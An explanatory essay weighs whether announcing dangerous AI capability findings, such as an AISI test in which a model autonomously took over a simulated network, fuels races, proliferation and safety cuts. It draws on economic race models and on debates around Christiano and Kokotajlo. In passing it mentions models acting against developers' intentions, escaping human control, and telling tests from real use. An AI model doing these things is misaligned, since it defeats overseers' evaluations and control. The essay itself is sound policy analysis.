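# Whether publicizing dangerous AI capability findings accelerates races and proliferation

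## The argument against announcing dangerous AI capabilities, and its premises

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) and outside testers sometimes discover that a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone make a biological weapon. Whoever holds such a dangerous-capability finding must decide whom to tell. Telling the public gives possible victims time to prepare and lets outsiders judge how the developer and the government respond. The argument against announcing is that competitors, hostile states and criminals also learn that the capability is possible, and some of them try to develop it. On this view, publicity contributes to a race, meaning a competition in which each party gains from being first and may give up safety to get there.

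Suppose an evaluator is testing an unreleased model. She places it on a mock company network and tells it to attack. Without further help, it maps the machines, steals passwords, moves from one computer to the next and takes control of the whole network. She can stay silent and leave the matter with the developer, report the result to a government agency in confidence, warn the people who make and run the software that the model exploited, or publish. Because she can't undo a disclosure, telling fewer people at first leaves her free to decide later whether to tell more.

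The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built a similar 32-step simulation, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model, made by the American developer Anthropic, had completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. A published report can include such caveats, but hurried readers will mostly remember that an AI took over a network.

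### What the tests measure

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests how much harm a model could do if someone misused it or if it acted against its developer's intentions. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) lists nine abilities worth testing for, including attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring weapons and building new AI systems. It distinguishes these tests from alignment evaluations, which measure whether a model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully. Asking a model to do something often fails to reveal all it can do, so testers try different instructions and sometimes train the model further, a process known as elicitation. Even after elicitation, finding a capability is much stronger evidence than failing to find one. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), current tests cannot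 rule out that a model has a given harmful capability.

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance by a developer or regulator, at which extra safeguards or reports are required. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, calls such arrangements if-then commitments and notes that they depend on accurate evaluations. Thresholds also matter for disclosure, because a developer can report that its model has crossed one without revealing the score.

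Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run the model themselves. Its developer cannot recall it or monitor what people do with their copies. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), open-weight models catch up with the capabilities of closed systems within a few months. If that holds for dangerous capabilities too, a capability that one company now keeps on its own servers may soon be available to anyone, whether or not the finder announces it.

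### How much to tell, and to whom

The word "announce" covers acts that differ a good deal in what they give away.

| What the finder tells | In the network case | What a rival could take from it |
|---|---|---|
| That the capability exists | A model has taken over a test network unaided | The feasibility signal: the bare information that it can be done |
| How strong it is | The success rate, the number of steps, the absence of defenders | A target, and a measure of how far behind the rival is |
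| How the developer or tester obtained it | Training methods, instructions, tools, test tasks | A method to copy |
| The model itself | The trained parameters | The capability, ready to use |

*Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, provides terms for these differences. An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. In a data hazard, the danger lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In an idea hazard, a general idea is enough, such as using a fission reaction to make a bomb. A developer with the right preparation can work out the details, and sometimes just demonstrating that something is possible makes an imitator more likely to succeed. Training methods and model parameters are data hazards in this sense, while a report that a model can take over a network is an idea hazard even if it leaves out the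 method.

Bostrom adds a third type, the attention hazard, in which publicity makes an already available option stand out to someone who would misuse it. An adversary has to search among many ways to do harm, and anyone who points to the most potent ones does part of that search for him. Repeating information can therefore be risky even when it is already public.

Bostrom also writes that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices the secrecy may infer that the idea is valuable. A developer that abruptly shelves a model and refuses to explain why could give adversaries the same clue. Bostrom's typology catalogues the ways information can cause harm, but expressly leaves aside how common or serious they are and how they compare with the benefits. It therefore does not settle whether to disclose a finding, and he did not intend it to.

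Sharing evaluation methods calls for more caution than it might seem to. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), a quantitative test for a dangerous capability can guide someone trying to build that capability, presumably because they can check each attempt against it. For a similar reason, *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) places detailed evaluation methods in a "gray area", even for exchange among government AI safety institutes.

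The finder also chooses whether to tell nobody, a government in confidence, selected defenders, or the public. Confidential reporting means giving the finding to a government body that may not, or need not, publish it. Coordinated disclosure means telling those who can fix a weakness first and the public later, on an agreed schedule. A finding can leak even when its audience is restricted. There is some risk even before the evaluator decides whom to tell. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that a company increases its information security risks when it shares internal test results with outside evaluators.

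*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme that sends different information to different recipients. Details of training methods and planned training runs go only to government. Evidence of dangerous capabilities goes to government, independent experts and other developers, provided that those developers contribute reports of their own. Developers are included so that they can improve their precautions. But in the argument against announcing, they are the rivals, and under this scheme they would hear of the network attack while the public might not. Kolt and colleagues would let a developer limit reports of dual-use capabilities (those with both peaceful and harmful uses) to some government bodies, and they list interception by malicious actors among the problems a reporting system must face.

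Who should hear about dangerous AI capabilities is partly a political question. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) describes two camps. Technocrats may fear that wide public engagement would produce more heated argument than understanding. Proponents of direct democracy may answer that the stakes are too high to leave to programmers, chief executives and government insiders.

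### Three harms

People who warn that an announcement will "fuel a race" may mean any of three harms. The first is acceleration, where rivals reach a capability sooner than they would have without the announcement. The second is proliferation, where more actors gain the capability by developing it independently, stealing it or copying it. One way to copy it is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to reproduce its abilities. The third is reduced safety, where a developer drops tests or safeguards to keep up with rivals.

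Races and proliferation can occur separately. A rival that already has a comparable model may respond to the news by releasing it a month early with half the planned tests, which reduces safety even though the rival didn't reach the capability any sooner. A criminal group that could never have trained such a model may steal one, which increases the number of holders without speeding up the leading companies. The remedies also differ. Keeping training methods secret would not prevent the rushed release, and better protection of the model's parameters would reduce theft whether or not anyone made an announcement.

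Writers on AI races warn most often about cuts to safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that when competitors announce breakthrough capabilities, other developers feel pressure to respond quickly with their own releases and often cut short planned safety evaluations. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) extends the worry to governments, whose officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of an AI system rather than fall behind a rival.

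Bostrom ranked the harms in that order because he thought openness in AI research would have only a modest influence on the speed of development, and that its effect on the closeness of the race mattered more. Suppose a team has a working system but needs six more months to build and test the means of controlling it. It can take the six months if it has a long lead, but if a rival is close behind, it may have to choose between skipping the work and losing the lead to somebody less careful. Bostrom's main discussion concerns published science and source code. He was less sure about openness on capabilities and called its effect mixed, because it helps society oversee and adapt to AI but in some models risks making the race worse.

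### The five premises

Stated in full, the argument against announcing has five premises.

1. News: rivals learn from the announcement something that they did not know, or notice something that they had overlooked.
2. Timing: they would not soon have learned it anyway.
3. Response: having learned it, they try harder or cut safety.
4. Conversion: the extra effort brings the capability sooner or to more actors.
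5. Balance: this harm outweighs what defenders and the public gain.

The conclusion that the finder should not announce depends on all five premises, so a critic has to refute only one. The evaluator with her network result can test each premise in turn.

If a rival's own model has already taken over a similar test network, the rival learns nothing from a bare statement that the feat is possible, so News is false for that rival at that level of detail. It may still be true for a government that has paid no attention to the field, or for criminals who had not thought of using AI in this way. Even an audience that knows the capability exists may not know the training method behind it, and News would then be true of the method.

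An announcement brings a rival's success forward by the time the rival would otherwise have taken to learn that the capability is possible. Suppose a rival would learn this by itself in three months and then need a year of work. It would succeed in month twelve if the announcement came today, and in month fifteen without one. The difference would still be three months if the work took five years. If rivals would have found out within weeks, an announcement accelerates them very little. This calculation assumes that rivals respond to private knowledge just as they would to public news, which may not be so. A minister might ignore an adviser's memorandum but fund a crash programme after reading the same thing in a newspaper. In that case the announcement has made a known possibility prominent, as in an attention hazard, and the disagreement is again about News.

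A rival can also learn something new and important and carry on as before. It may already be using all the money and computer chips it can get. It may even become more careful. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for frontier AI developers, would have them all stop certain research whenever one discovers a sufficiently dangerous capability, and resume only after they have analysed it and put precautions in place. Under such an agreement, the evaluator's finding would slow the race. Although the proposal doesn't describe what companies actually do, it shows that Response depends on the arrangements among competitors as well as on the news.

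Effort does not always produce results, either. A company that doubles its budget for cyber research after reading the announcement may lack the staff or computing power to make progress, and a feasibility signal contains no instructions. If Conversion is false, the announcement has cost rivals money and changed little else. The argument about cutting safety needs a slightly different premise, because a rushed release can be dangerous even if the extra effort achieves nothing. It requires that the skipped tests or safeguards would have prevented some harm.

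If the first four premises are true, the announcement does damage. Whether it does more damage than good depends largely on the alternative. Compared with total silence, publication might let thousands of organisations repair their systems before they are attacked. Compared with a confidential report to government and a private warning to the main software firms, publication helps defenders less, and the case for it rests more on letting the public see what the government does with the information. An evaluator could reasonably reject Balance if the alternative is silence but accept it if the alternative is confidential disclosure.

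Refuting any one premise defeats this argument for silence, but there may be other reasons not to publish, such as a contract with the developer. The argument's strength also depends on what is disclosed. It is strongest against releasing the method or the model, since rivals learn the most from these and can most directly turn them into a capability, and weakest against stating only that the capability exists.

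### The early statement of the worry in AI

In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues set out the worry as it applies to dangerous-capability testing. The 21 authors, who included staff of the developers Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote mainly to urge developers to run such tests. Their section on hazards lists four kinds of information that the tests could reveal to the wrong people.

The first kind is the results themselves, which might demonstrate a new offensive technology and so spur investment in weapons programmes, cyber attacks or tools for repressing citizens. The authors recall the saying that the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. The second is the datasets used for testing, which somebody else could use to train a model. The third is elicitation techniques, which a bad actor might use to draw the same abilities out of a similar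 model. These techniques call for the most care when they took creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation to develop. The last is models that researchers have deliberately made dangerous in order to study them. When this work goes beyond off-the-shelf methods, the authors compare it to gain-of-function research in virology, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities to understand it.

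The same section also warns about competition. A developer that shares results before releasing a model may alert competitors to a coming product, and they may then rush their own releases and spend less time on safety. Dangerous capabilities also tend to accompany general ability, so a competitor that sees the results may discover that it is falling behind and decide to sacrifice safety to catch up. This warning relies on both News and Response. The section presents it as a possibility, citing theoretical work on races, and gives no example of a company that behaved this way. It does not address how soon competitors would have found out by themselves.

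Their remedy is partial disclosure, which they illustrate with a policy for reporting between developers. A company would promptly tell the others about unexpected or important alignment problems. For dangerous capabilities, it would report only that its model had passed certain thresholds, set high to avoid revealing fine detail, and would wait until release to share more. They do not extend this advice into a general case for secrecy. Elsewhere in the paper, they recommend that developers consider reporting evaluation results to outsiders, and they suggest demonstrating worrying capabilities to policymakers and the public.

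The sketch protects scores and methods and keeps the timing of the report coarse, but it still reveals that the capability exists. A competitor that hears that another company's model has passed a high threshold for attacking networks learns that the capability is feasible, and that it is behind if its own model has not passed. By the authors' own account, that knowledge could spur an investment or a hurried release. Whether it would depends on what the competitor already knew.

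## What competitors learn from an announcement

A company that hears of a competitor's success may start work on the same ability, may already be working on it, or may decide it is too late to bother. A small calculation shows how the same news can lead to any of these.

Suppose that building the capability would cost a company 40 units of money and that success would be worth 100. If the company puts its chance of success at 30%, it expects to make 0.3 × 100 − 40 = −10, so it stays out of the race. After a competitor's announcement shows that the capability is feasible, the company raises its estimate to 80%, expects to make 0.8 × 100 − 40 = 40, and enters the race. Its estimate stays below 100% because its own engineers may fail where others succeeded.

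Another company had already put its chances at 70%. It expected to make 30, so it would have gone ahead with or without the announcement.

The announcement raises a third company's estimate of its chance of success from 30% to 80%. But in its market the first to succeed takes most of the customers, and coming second is worth only 40. Since trying also costs 40, the company expects to make 0.8 × 40 − 40 = −8, so it stays out even though it believes the announcement.

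In each case, the company goes ahead if its estimated chance of success is higher than the cost divided by the prize. For the first two companies that threshold is 40%, and an announcement changes the decision only if it moves the estimate across that threshold. For the company that would come second, the threshold is 100%, so it would not go ahead whatever it learned about feasibility.

How much the estimate changes depends on who makes the claim. For simplicity, assume that the company could copy anything feasible and that developers always announce a real success. If the company thinks a developer that had not succeeded would still claim success seven times in ten, Bayes' rule raises its estimate from 30% to only 38%, and it stays out. If the claim comes from an independent evaluator that would wrongly report a success only one time in ten, the estimate rises to 81%. An evaluator's credibility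 therefore makes its findings more informative to competitors as well as more useful to governments.

Researchers do sometimes act on much weaker evidence. In 1989 University of Utah scientists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced that they had produced energy by nuclear fusion at room temperature. Hussain's *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties* says they had run a single experiment and had not verified it, because they wanted to beat an Italian team rumoured to be close. Other scientists rushed to repeat the experiment, most failed, and research on cold fusion tapered off. News and Response held here, but Conversion did not.

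### Research races in economics

Most early economic models of research races assumed that everyone knew the invention was possible. In some, a firm that fell even slightly behind dropped out, because it learned nothing from the leader's success except that it was losing. Choi's *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (1991) removed that assumption. In its model, firms must get through an intermediate stage without knowing the hazard rate, which is the chance of succeeding in the next moment if they have not yet succeeded. When one firm gets through, the other is less likely to win, but it also has reason to think that the project is easier than it feared, which Choi sums up as "If you can do that, why not me?" As Hussain describes the result, the firm behind speeds up instead of dropping out when this encouragement is the stronger effect.

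In Hussain's own model, several firms race for one invention that may be impossible, and each firm's research effort is proportional to its belief that the invention is possible. News that raised this belief from 30% to certainty would more than triple the firm's effort. The increase would be about 43% if the belief started at 70%, and about 11% if it started at 90%. So the second company in the example above, which would have gone ahead anyway, might still work harder after the announcement if it could find the money and staff. The model assumes that the first discovery ends the race, so it fits news of a promising early result better than news of the finished invention.

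This literature also has a counterpart to the company that believes the news and stays out. *Designing Dynamic Contests* (Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, 2019) models a two-stage contest between two competitors. Nobody knows at the start whether stage A is possible. Anyone who completes it can certainly complete stage B, though stage B takes longer on average. Effort costs money, and neither competitor can see how far the other has got. The organiser can see both competitors' progress and chooses what to tell them and when.

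Suppose the organiser announces at once that one competitor has finished stage A. The leader carries on if the final prize is at least c/μ, where c is the cost of effort per unit of time and μ is the average rate at which a competitor working on stage B succeeds. That is simply the expected cost of finishing. The competitor behind carries on only if the prize is at least

(c/μ) × (1 + (2μ + r)/λ)

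where λ is the rate of success in stage A and r is the discount rate, which measures how much less a later payment is worth. With illustrative values of c = 1, μ = 0.5, λ = 2 and r = 0.1, the leader needs a prize of 2 and the competitor behind needs 3.1. If the prize is 2.5, the announcement proves to the competitor behind that stage A is possible, and the competitor quits.

The organiser wants the invention, so Bimpikis and colleagues look for the disclosure policy most likely to produce it. If the organiser announces progress immediately, each competitor can infer from silence that the other has also failed so far, so both lose hope faster and quit sooner. If the organiser reveals nothing until someone finishes the whole contest, someone is more likely to finish for the same expected prize money. But the finish tends to come later, because one competitor may give up without learning that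 the other has completed stage A. Staying silent until a well-chosen date and then revealing any progress works better than announcing it immediately. It also works better than complete silence when stage B is very long and the competitors start out sufficiently doubtful.

A contest organiser wants contestants to work as hard as possible, whereas a developer may want its rivals to slow down. If every developer reliably announced dangerous capabilities as soon as it found them, the others could infer from a year without announcements that nobody had succeeded, and some might lose interest. Coordinated disclosure delays publication, so it looks a little like the policy that gets the most work out of the contestants. The similarity is limited because the organiser pays for intermediate progress and commits to a schedule that both contestants know, and no one does either for dangerous AI capabilities.

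Most races have no organiser, and the firm that succeeds decides for itself what to reveal. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models this choice in a two-stage race between two firms. The first stage may be impossible, working on it costs money, and either firm can leave for good at any time. A firm that solves the first stage can disclose its solution and collect a reward, but its rival can then use the solution to start on the second stage too. In the model's only symmetric equilibrium (a strategy that is best for each firm when the other also follows it), a firm discloses an early success, keeps a later one secret, and quits if it has not succeeded by a certain date.

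Firms conceal a success because a rival without one eventually gives up, and disclosing shortly before then would keep the rival from quitting. In Song and Zhao's numerical example, firms believe there is an 80% chance that the first stage is possible. They disclose any success up to time 0.103 and conceal any success between then and 0.294, when firms without one quit. If the cost of research falls from 0.8 to 0.2 per unit of time, both times move more than one unit later, but the period of secrecy stays the same length.

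By the same logic, announcing a dangerous capability would do the most to spread it when a rival was about to cancel its own programme. But the model probably overstates the effect of announcing only that a capability is possible, because disclosure in the model also reveals the solution.

An announcement can reveal the general approach, which is more than the bare fact of success but less than the full solution. Akcigit and Liu (2013), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, observe that firms do not reveal their dead ends, because they benefit when competitors work in the wrong direction. A developer that says which approach worked gives up some of that benefit, even if it keeps the details secret.

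### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a language model that works through a problem in a long series of written steps before answering. The company reported large gains in mathematics, science and programming, and attributed them to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results during training. Its charts showed accuracy rising with more of this training and with more time to think about each question. OpenAI kept the training recipe secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users.

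About ten weeks later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek previewed a similar model. In January 2025 it released R1, an open-weight model that did about as well as the full version of o1 on several standard tests, and published a paper explaining how it had trained the model.

DeepSeek had a good deal under way before September, so the four months between the signal and its copy were not the full time it needed. In February 2024 it published a paper on mathematical reasoning that introduced group relative policy optimization, the reinforcement-learning algorithm it later used for R1. The algorithm has a model answer the same question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. DeepSeek also had the chips, the staff and, by December, a strong general model to train.

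Before OpenAI released o1, DeepSeek may have lacked confidence that spending heavily on training models to reason at greater length would pay off. The charts OpenAI published with o1 were good evidence that it would. DeepSeek's R1 paper credits OpenAI with being the first to improve models by having them reason at greater length. It doesn't say when DeepSeek decided to try this itself, so it is hard to estimate how many months o1 saved the company. DeepSeek's initial confidence seems to have been closer to 70% than 30%. If DeepSeek also trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, as OpenAI alleges, the release gave it training data as well as evidence that the method worked.

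The episode suggests that keeping a method secret is weak protection against a rival that already has most of the parts. It is weaker evidence about dangerous-capability findings, because OpenAI had named its general approach and let customers use the model. An evaluator who reports only that an unreleased model took over a test network does not reveal how the model was built or give outsiders access to it.

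### Keeping a model back

Anthropic has tried not publicizing its AI capabilities. It wrote in March 2023 that it had trained a first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to customers once the best public models had come closer to Claude's capabilities. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, recommends stricter publication rules and cites Anthropic's statement that it rarely published capabilities research because it did not want to speed up AI progress.

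Anthropic evidently believed that rivals would respond if it released Claude. Its decision to hold the model back doesn't show whether that belief was right, because nobody knows how rivals would have reacted to a release. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, before Anthropic had released Claude.

ChatGPT itself is better evidence of a response. Wasil and colleagues write that its release appears to have increased both acceleration and hype. It showed competitors how many people wanted to use a conversational model. They hardly needed it to learn that such a model was possible, because Google had shown its own, LaMDA, in 2021.

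In the worked example, this changes the prize but not the probability. A company that puts its chances at 70% but thinks success is worth only 50 expects to lose 5 and stays out. If it learns that success is worth 100, it expects to make 30. A dangerous-capability finding could have the same effect on a military or intelligence agency that already believed the capability was possible but had not considered how useful it would be.

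### Christiano's case for sharing

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, argues that competitors learn relatively little from published findings and that everyone else learns a lot. At the time, he ran the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team, ARC Evals (later the independent organisation METR), studied language-model agents, which are language models set up to carry out multi-step tasks, often with tools. Christiano wanted the team to publish its tests, its results and its view of the agents' strengths and weaknesses, even where this revealed small improvements in the agents' design.

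He expects the people pushing AI forward fastest to be the least affected. They work with language models every day and already know roughly what they can do, so written results mostly inform outsiders. More enthusiasm would also bring diminishing returns, because they are already pushing hard and computing power, money and trained researchers are limited. He thinks government policy and the companies' own safety policies depend more on clear evidence and agreement about what it means, so the same report should affect policy more than investment.

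He also doubts that many useful ideas stay undiscovered for long. His example is chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Several people discovered it independently within two months after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020, and OpenAI's staff had discussed it before they trained the model. If that is typical, Timing often fails even when an announcement contains something new.

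Christiano thinks sharing capability findings also has benefits, because developers who underestimate their models protect them poorly. They may wrongly assume, for instance, that a model cannot tell a test from real use. He makes what he calls a wild guess that the benefits of sharing are 5 to 10 times the harm from acceleration.

He bases that ratio on judgement rather than data. He says the essay is not a complete or convincing case. He had also encouraged ARC Evals to do this work. He writes mainly about the risk that AI systems escape human control, so someone more worried about criminals or hostile states would have to count harms that he hardly discusses.

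ARC Evals was more cautious in practice. When it described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude in August 2023, it left out the transcripts and details of the agents. It reported how many agents had completed each task, which made it harder for developers to compare their models and compete over the results.

### A day now for half a day later

Part of Christiano's argument is that acceleration does less harm than people fear, because slower progress later makes up for some of the lost time. Suppose that publicity about agents attracts investment and brings AI progress forward by one day. The new investors make the easy improvements now, so those improvements can't speed up progress later. He guesses that this slows later progress by half a day.

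He also guesses that a day is worth about twice as much once AI systems are very powerful. Researchers will be able to study systems closer to the dangerous ones, and governments will be paying more attention. So the world loses one day worth 1 and gains half a day worth 2 per day:

−1 + (0.5 × 2) = 0

On these figures, the acceleration does no net harm. Christiano calls such a trade "probably" positive because later days might be worth more than twice as much as earlier ones, though he still expects faster investment in AI generally to do some harm.

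The net result depends on how much of a day's acceleration now is offset by slower progress later, when each day counts double. For agents, Christiano considers an offset of anything from 0 to 0.9 of a day reasonable, which gives a net result between −1 and +0.8. For other kinds of progress, the offset may be negative. If a day's acceleration now led to another half-day's acceleration later, the net result would be −1 − (0.5 × 2) = −2. Christiano expects the offset to be positive for work on software and neglected areas, and negative for more and better computing hardware. He notes that it must average zero across all kinds of progress, because bringing everything forward by a day brings powerful AI forward by exactly a day.

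In 2026, large technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year, much of it on data centres and chips. Reading an evaluation cannot lead a company to buy more chips if it is already buying every one it can get, which supports Christiano's point about diminishing returns. But the growth in spending since 2023 shows that investment was still far from its ceiling when he wrote. Even if each extra dollar achieves less than the last, investors may supply many more if they come to believe that the potential payoff is larger.

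Accepting faster progress now in exchange for slower progress later looks like a worse trade than it did in 2023. Christiano could then describe agents as a neglected area with easy gains, but developers have since invested heavily in them. He also argued that once companies had bought up the available chips, further growth would be slow because it would require new factories. Today's spending helps pay for those factories, so a later slowdown may make up for less of the lost time.

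His claim that insiders already know holds best for models that competitors can use themselves. When a company finds a dangerous capability in a model it has not released, engineers elsewhere have to rely on rumour and on what their own models can do.

### What safety researchers thought

In 2023 the foundation Open Philanthropy was planning to fund better measurements of what language models can do in the real world. The staff member in charge expected this work to bring superhuman AI sooner, but thought the benefits outweighed the harm. To check that most informed people did not disagree, she surveyed 47 relatively senior people who had worked full time for several years on reducing existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster).

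Thirty of the 47 people replied. Leaving aside other uses of the money, 25 thought the programme was positive or leaned that way, one leaned negative, and four had no idea. Their first reactions were less settled, with 16 liking the plan and 11 feeling torn. Even if the other 17 had all opposed the programme, its supporters would still have been a narrow majority.

A bigger problem is that the organiser chose the 47 herself, though she tried to include academics, company staff, policy specialists and researchers known for their pessimism. She also had considerable influence over funding in the field, and the replies were not anonymous. One critic said an independent party should have run the survey. The organiser also disclosed that she was married to the head of ARC Evals's parent organisation, a marriage that made ARC Evals ineligible for the money.

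The question was about the programme as a whole, so the answers are mainly evidence about Balance. A respondent could expect rivals to speed up and still approve of the programme. One respondent who said they had no idea had a different worry, that evaluations would create a false sense of security.

### Are rivals already racing as hard as they can?

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, used to believe that announcing milestones toward human-level AI would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway. If he is right, announcements won't make the leading companies race much harder, whatever they learn from them.

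He also proposed that companies be much more open. They would publish their most important internal measurements, give thousands of outside researchers access to unreleased models, and let employees talk about how the company uses those models. A critic replied that, even without distillation, this would greatly speed up other American companies and the developers of open-weight models by pointing them towards the right research and helping them justify and raise very large investments.

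The objection can be correct even if every company is working as hard as it can. A company can put all its effort into an unpromising approach, then change course when it learns what worked elsewhere. Investors may also increase its budget after a competitor succeeds. Another participant answered that investors and people in the industry already know roughly what is happening, while the wider public can dismiss it as hype until a credible source confirms it. The critic suggested that the disagreement might be mainly about the size of the speed-up, but nobody in the exchange estimated it.

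Both of the critic's mechanisms seem likely to matter more for smaller developers than for the leaders. A company with few chips can't test every approach, so it gains more from knowing which one works. It is also more likely to be short of money, and news that someone's model has taken over a test network gives it something to show investors, even without technical details.

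## Whether knowing a rival's capability makes a race less safe

If a company already uses every chip and engineer it can get, its only quick response to a competitor's announcement is to do less safety work. It might skip its remaining tests to get ahead if it learns that it is almost level, or decide that the race isn't worth the risk if it learns that it is far behind. Economists and political scientists have modelled both reactions, and which matters more depends largely on how much luck the race involves.

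### Three states of knowledge

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, uniformly distributed between 0 and μ, and then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

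A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes capability in this model as the speed at which a firm could develop the technology without precautions, given its talent, money and other resources. The upper limit μ shows how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping all precautions raises a team's score by at most 1. If μ is 0.5, a team with no precautions always beats a team with complete ones. If μ is 3, a strong team can often win without taking any risk.

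Armstrong and colleagues worked out the equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Take two teams with e = 1 and μ = 3, both at full safety. If one team lowers its safety by 0.03, its chance of winning rises by 0.03/3, so it gains 0.01 on average. But it would have won half the time anyway, and each of those wins now carries a 3% risk of disaster, so it loses 0.015 on average. The loss is larger than the gain, so both teams stay at full safety. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this case, because researchers knew their resources but not how hard the problem was.

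If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risk, because they would probably lose if they were careful. In the same example, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/2 and reaches full safety only if x is at least 2.

If all capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the capability gap Δ between the top two teams. When the leader's safety is s, the second team can win by setting its own safety just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is how much less a team values a rival's win than its own. The second team therefore undercuts the leader whenever s is greater than Δ/e. To prevent this, the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if the gap is larger than e.

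Publicity can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous. In one example, e is still 1, μ is still 3, and the two capabilities are 2.5 and 2.3. When each team knows only its own capability, both are confident enough to choose full safety, and there is no risk of disaster. Once they know how close they are, the leader lowers its safety to 0.2, and the risk rises to 80%. If the capabilities are instead 1.2 and 0.1, a leader that knows only its own capability fears a stronger rival and chooses safety of 0.6, so the risk is 40%. Once the leader learns that its rival is far behind, the risk falls to zero.

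Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall risk of disaster for n teams.

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| No capability, not even their own | 1 − μ/(en) if μ is below en, otherwise 0 |
| Only their own capability | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if μ is below en − e + 1, otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) |
| Every team's capability | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ is below e, otherwise 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) |

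Some examples show how far the results can differ.

| Race | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 3 | 40% | 50% | 54% |

With two bitter rivals and μ = 3, the risk is 2²/(3 × 3²) = 4/27 under private knowledge and 8/27 under public knowledge. When knowledge is private, the race is dangerous only if both teams have capabilities below 2, which has a probability of 4/9. That probability rises to 5/9 under public knowledge, where the race is dangerous if the teams' capabilities are within 1 of each other. The winner of a dangerous race also takes larger risks on average when knowledge is public.

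Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when e = 0.5 and μ = 1. Capability now matters less, and under private knowledge even a team with the highest possible capability takes a one-in-three risk. Under public knowledge, a leader takes no risk if it is ahead by at least 0.5, which happens in a quarter of races.

The number of teams can matter more than what they know. If news of a breakthrough drew three more teams into the first race in the table, the risk under private knowledge would rise from 15% to 50%, whereas publicity among the original two would raise it only to 30%. Extra teams lower the risk if capability matters far more than cutting corners. At μ = 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk under private knowledge from 1.3% to 0.5%, because the winner will almost certainly be a strong team that can be careful and still win.

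### Adding luck

In this model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped that assumption. In their version two states compete, and the one with the higher score wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−m × lead))

where the lead is the difference between their scores and m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the winner is a matter of pure chance. As m grows, the result approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues, and even a tiny lead brings certain victory.

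Luck makes cutting corners less tempting, because giving up safety then raises a state's chance of winning by less. Without luck, two equally capable rivals who know they are equal drop all their precautions. With luck, the payoffs imply that each chooses a safety level of 2/(me), capped at 1, which is full safety. When enmity (e) is 0.9, they take no risk if m is below about 2.2, but at m = 20 their safety is only 0.11.

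Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted the risk for μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9. They found that private knowledge is more dangerous than public knowledge below m = 6, and that the order then switches. Solving their equations for a few values of m gives approximately these risks of disaster:

| Decisiveness | Chance that a lead of 0.2 wins | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
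| m = 3 | 65% | 0% | 28% | 18% |
| m = 6 | 77% | 5% | 43% | 44% |
| m = 20 | 98% | 16% | 49% | 55% |
| No luck | 100% | 20% | 49.5% | 49.5% |

In this example, publicity lowers the risk by about 10 percentage points compared with private knowledge in a race with a lot of luck (m = 3), and raises it by about 6 in a decisive race (m = 20). Without luck, the risks with private and public knowledge are equal only because of the value chosen for μ. At μ = 2, they would be 30% with private knowledge and 38% with public knowledge.

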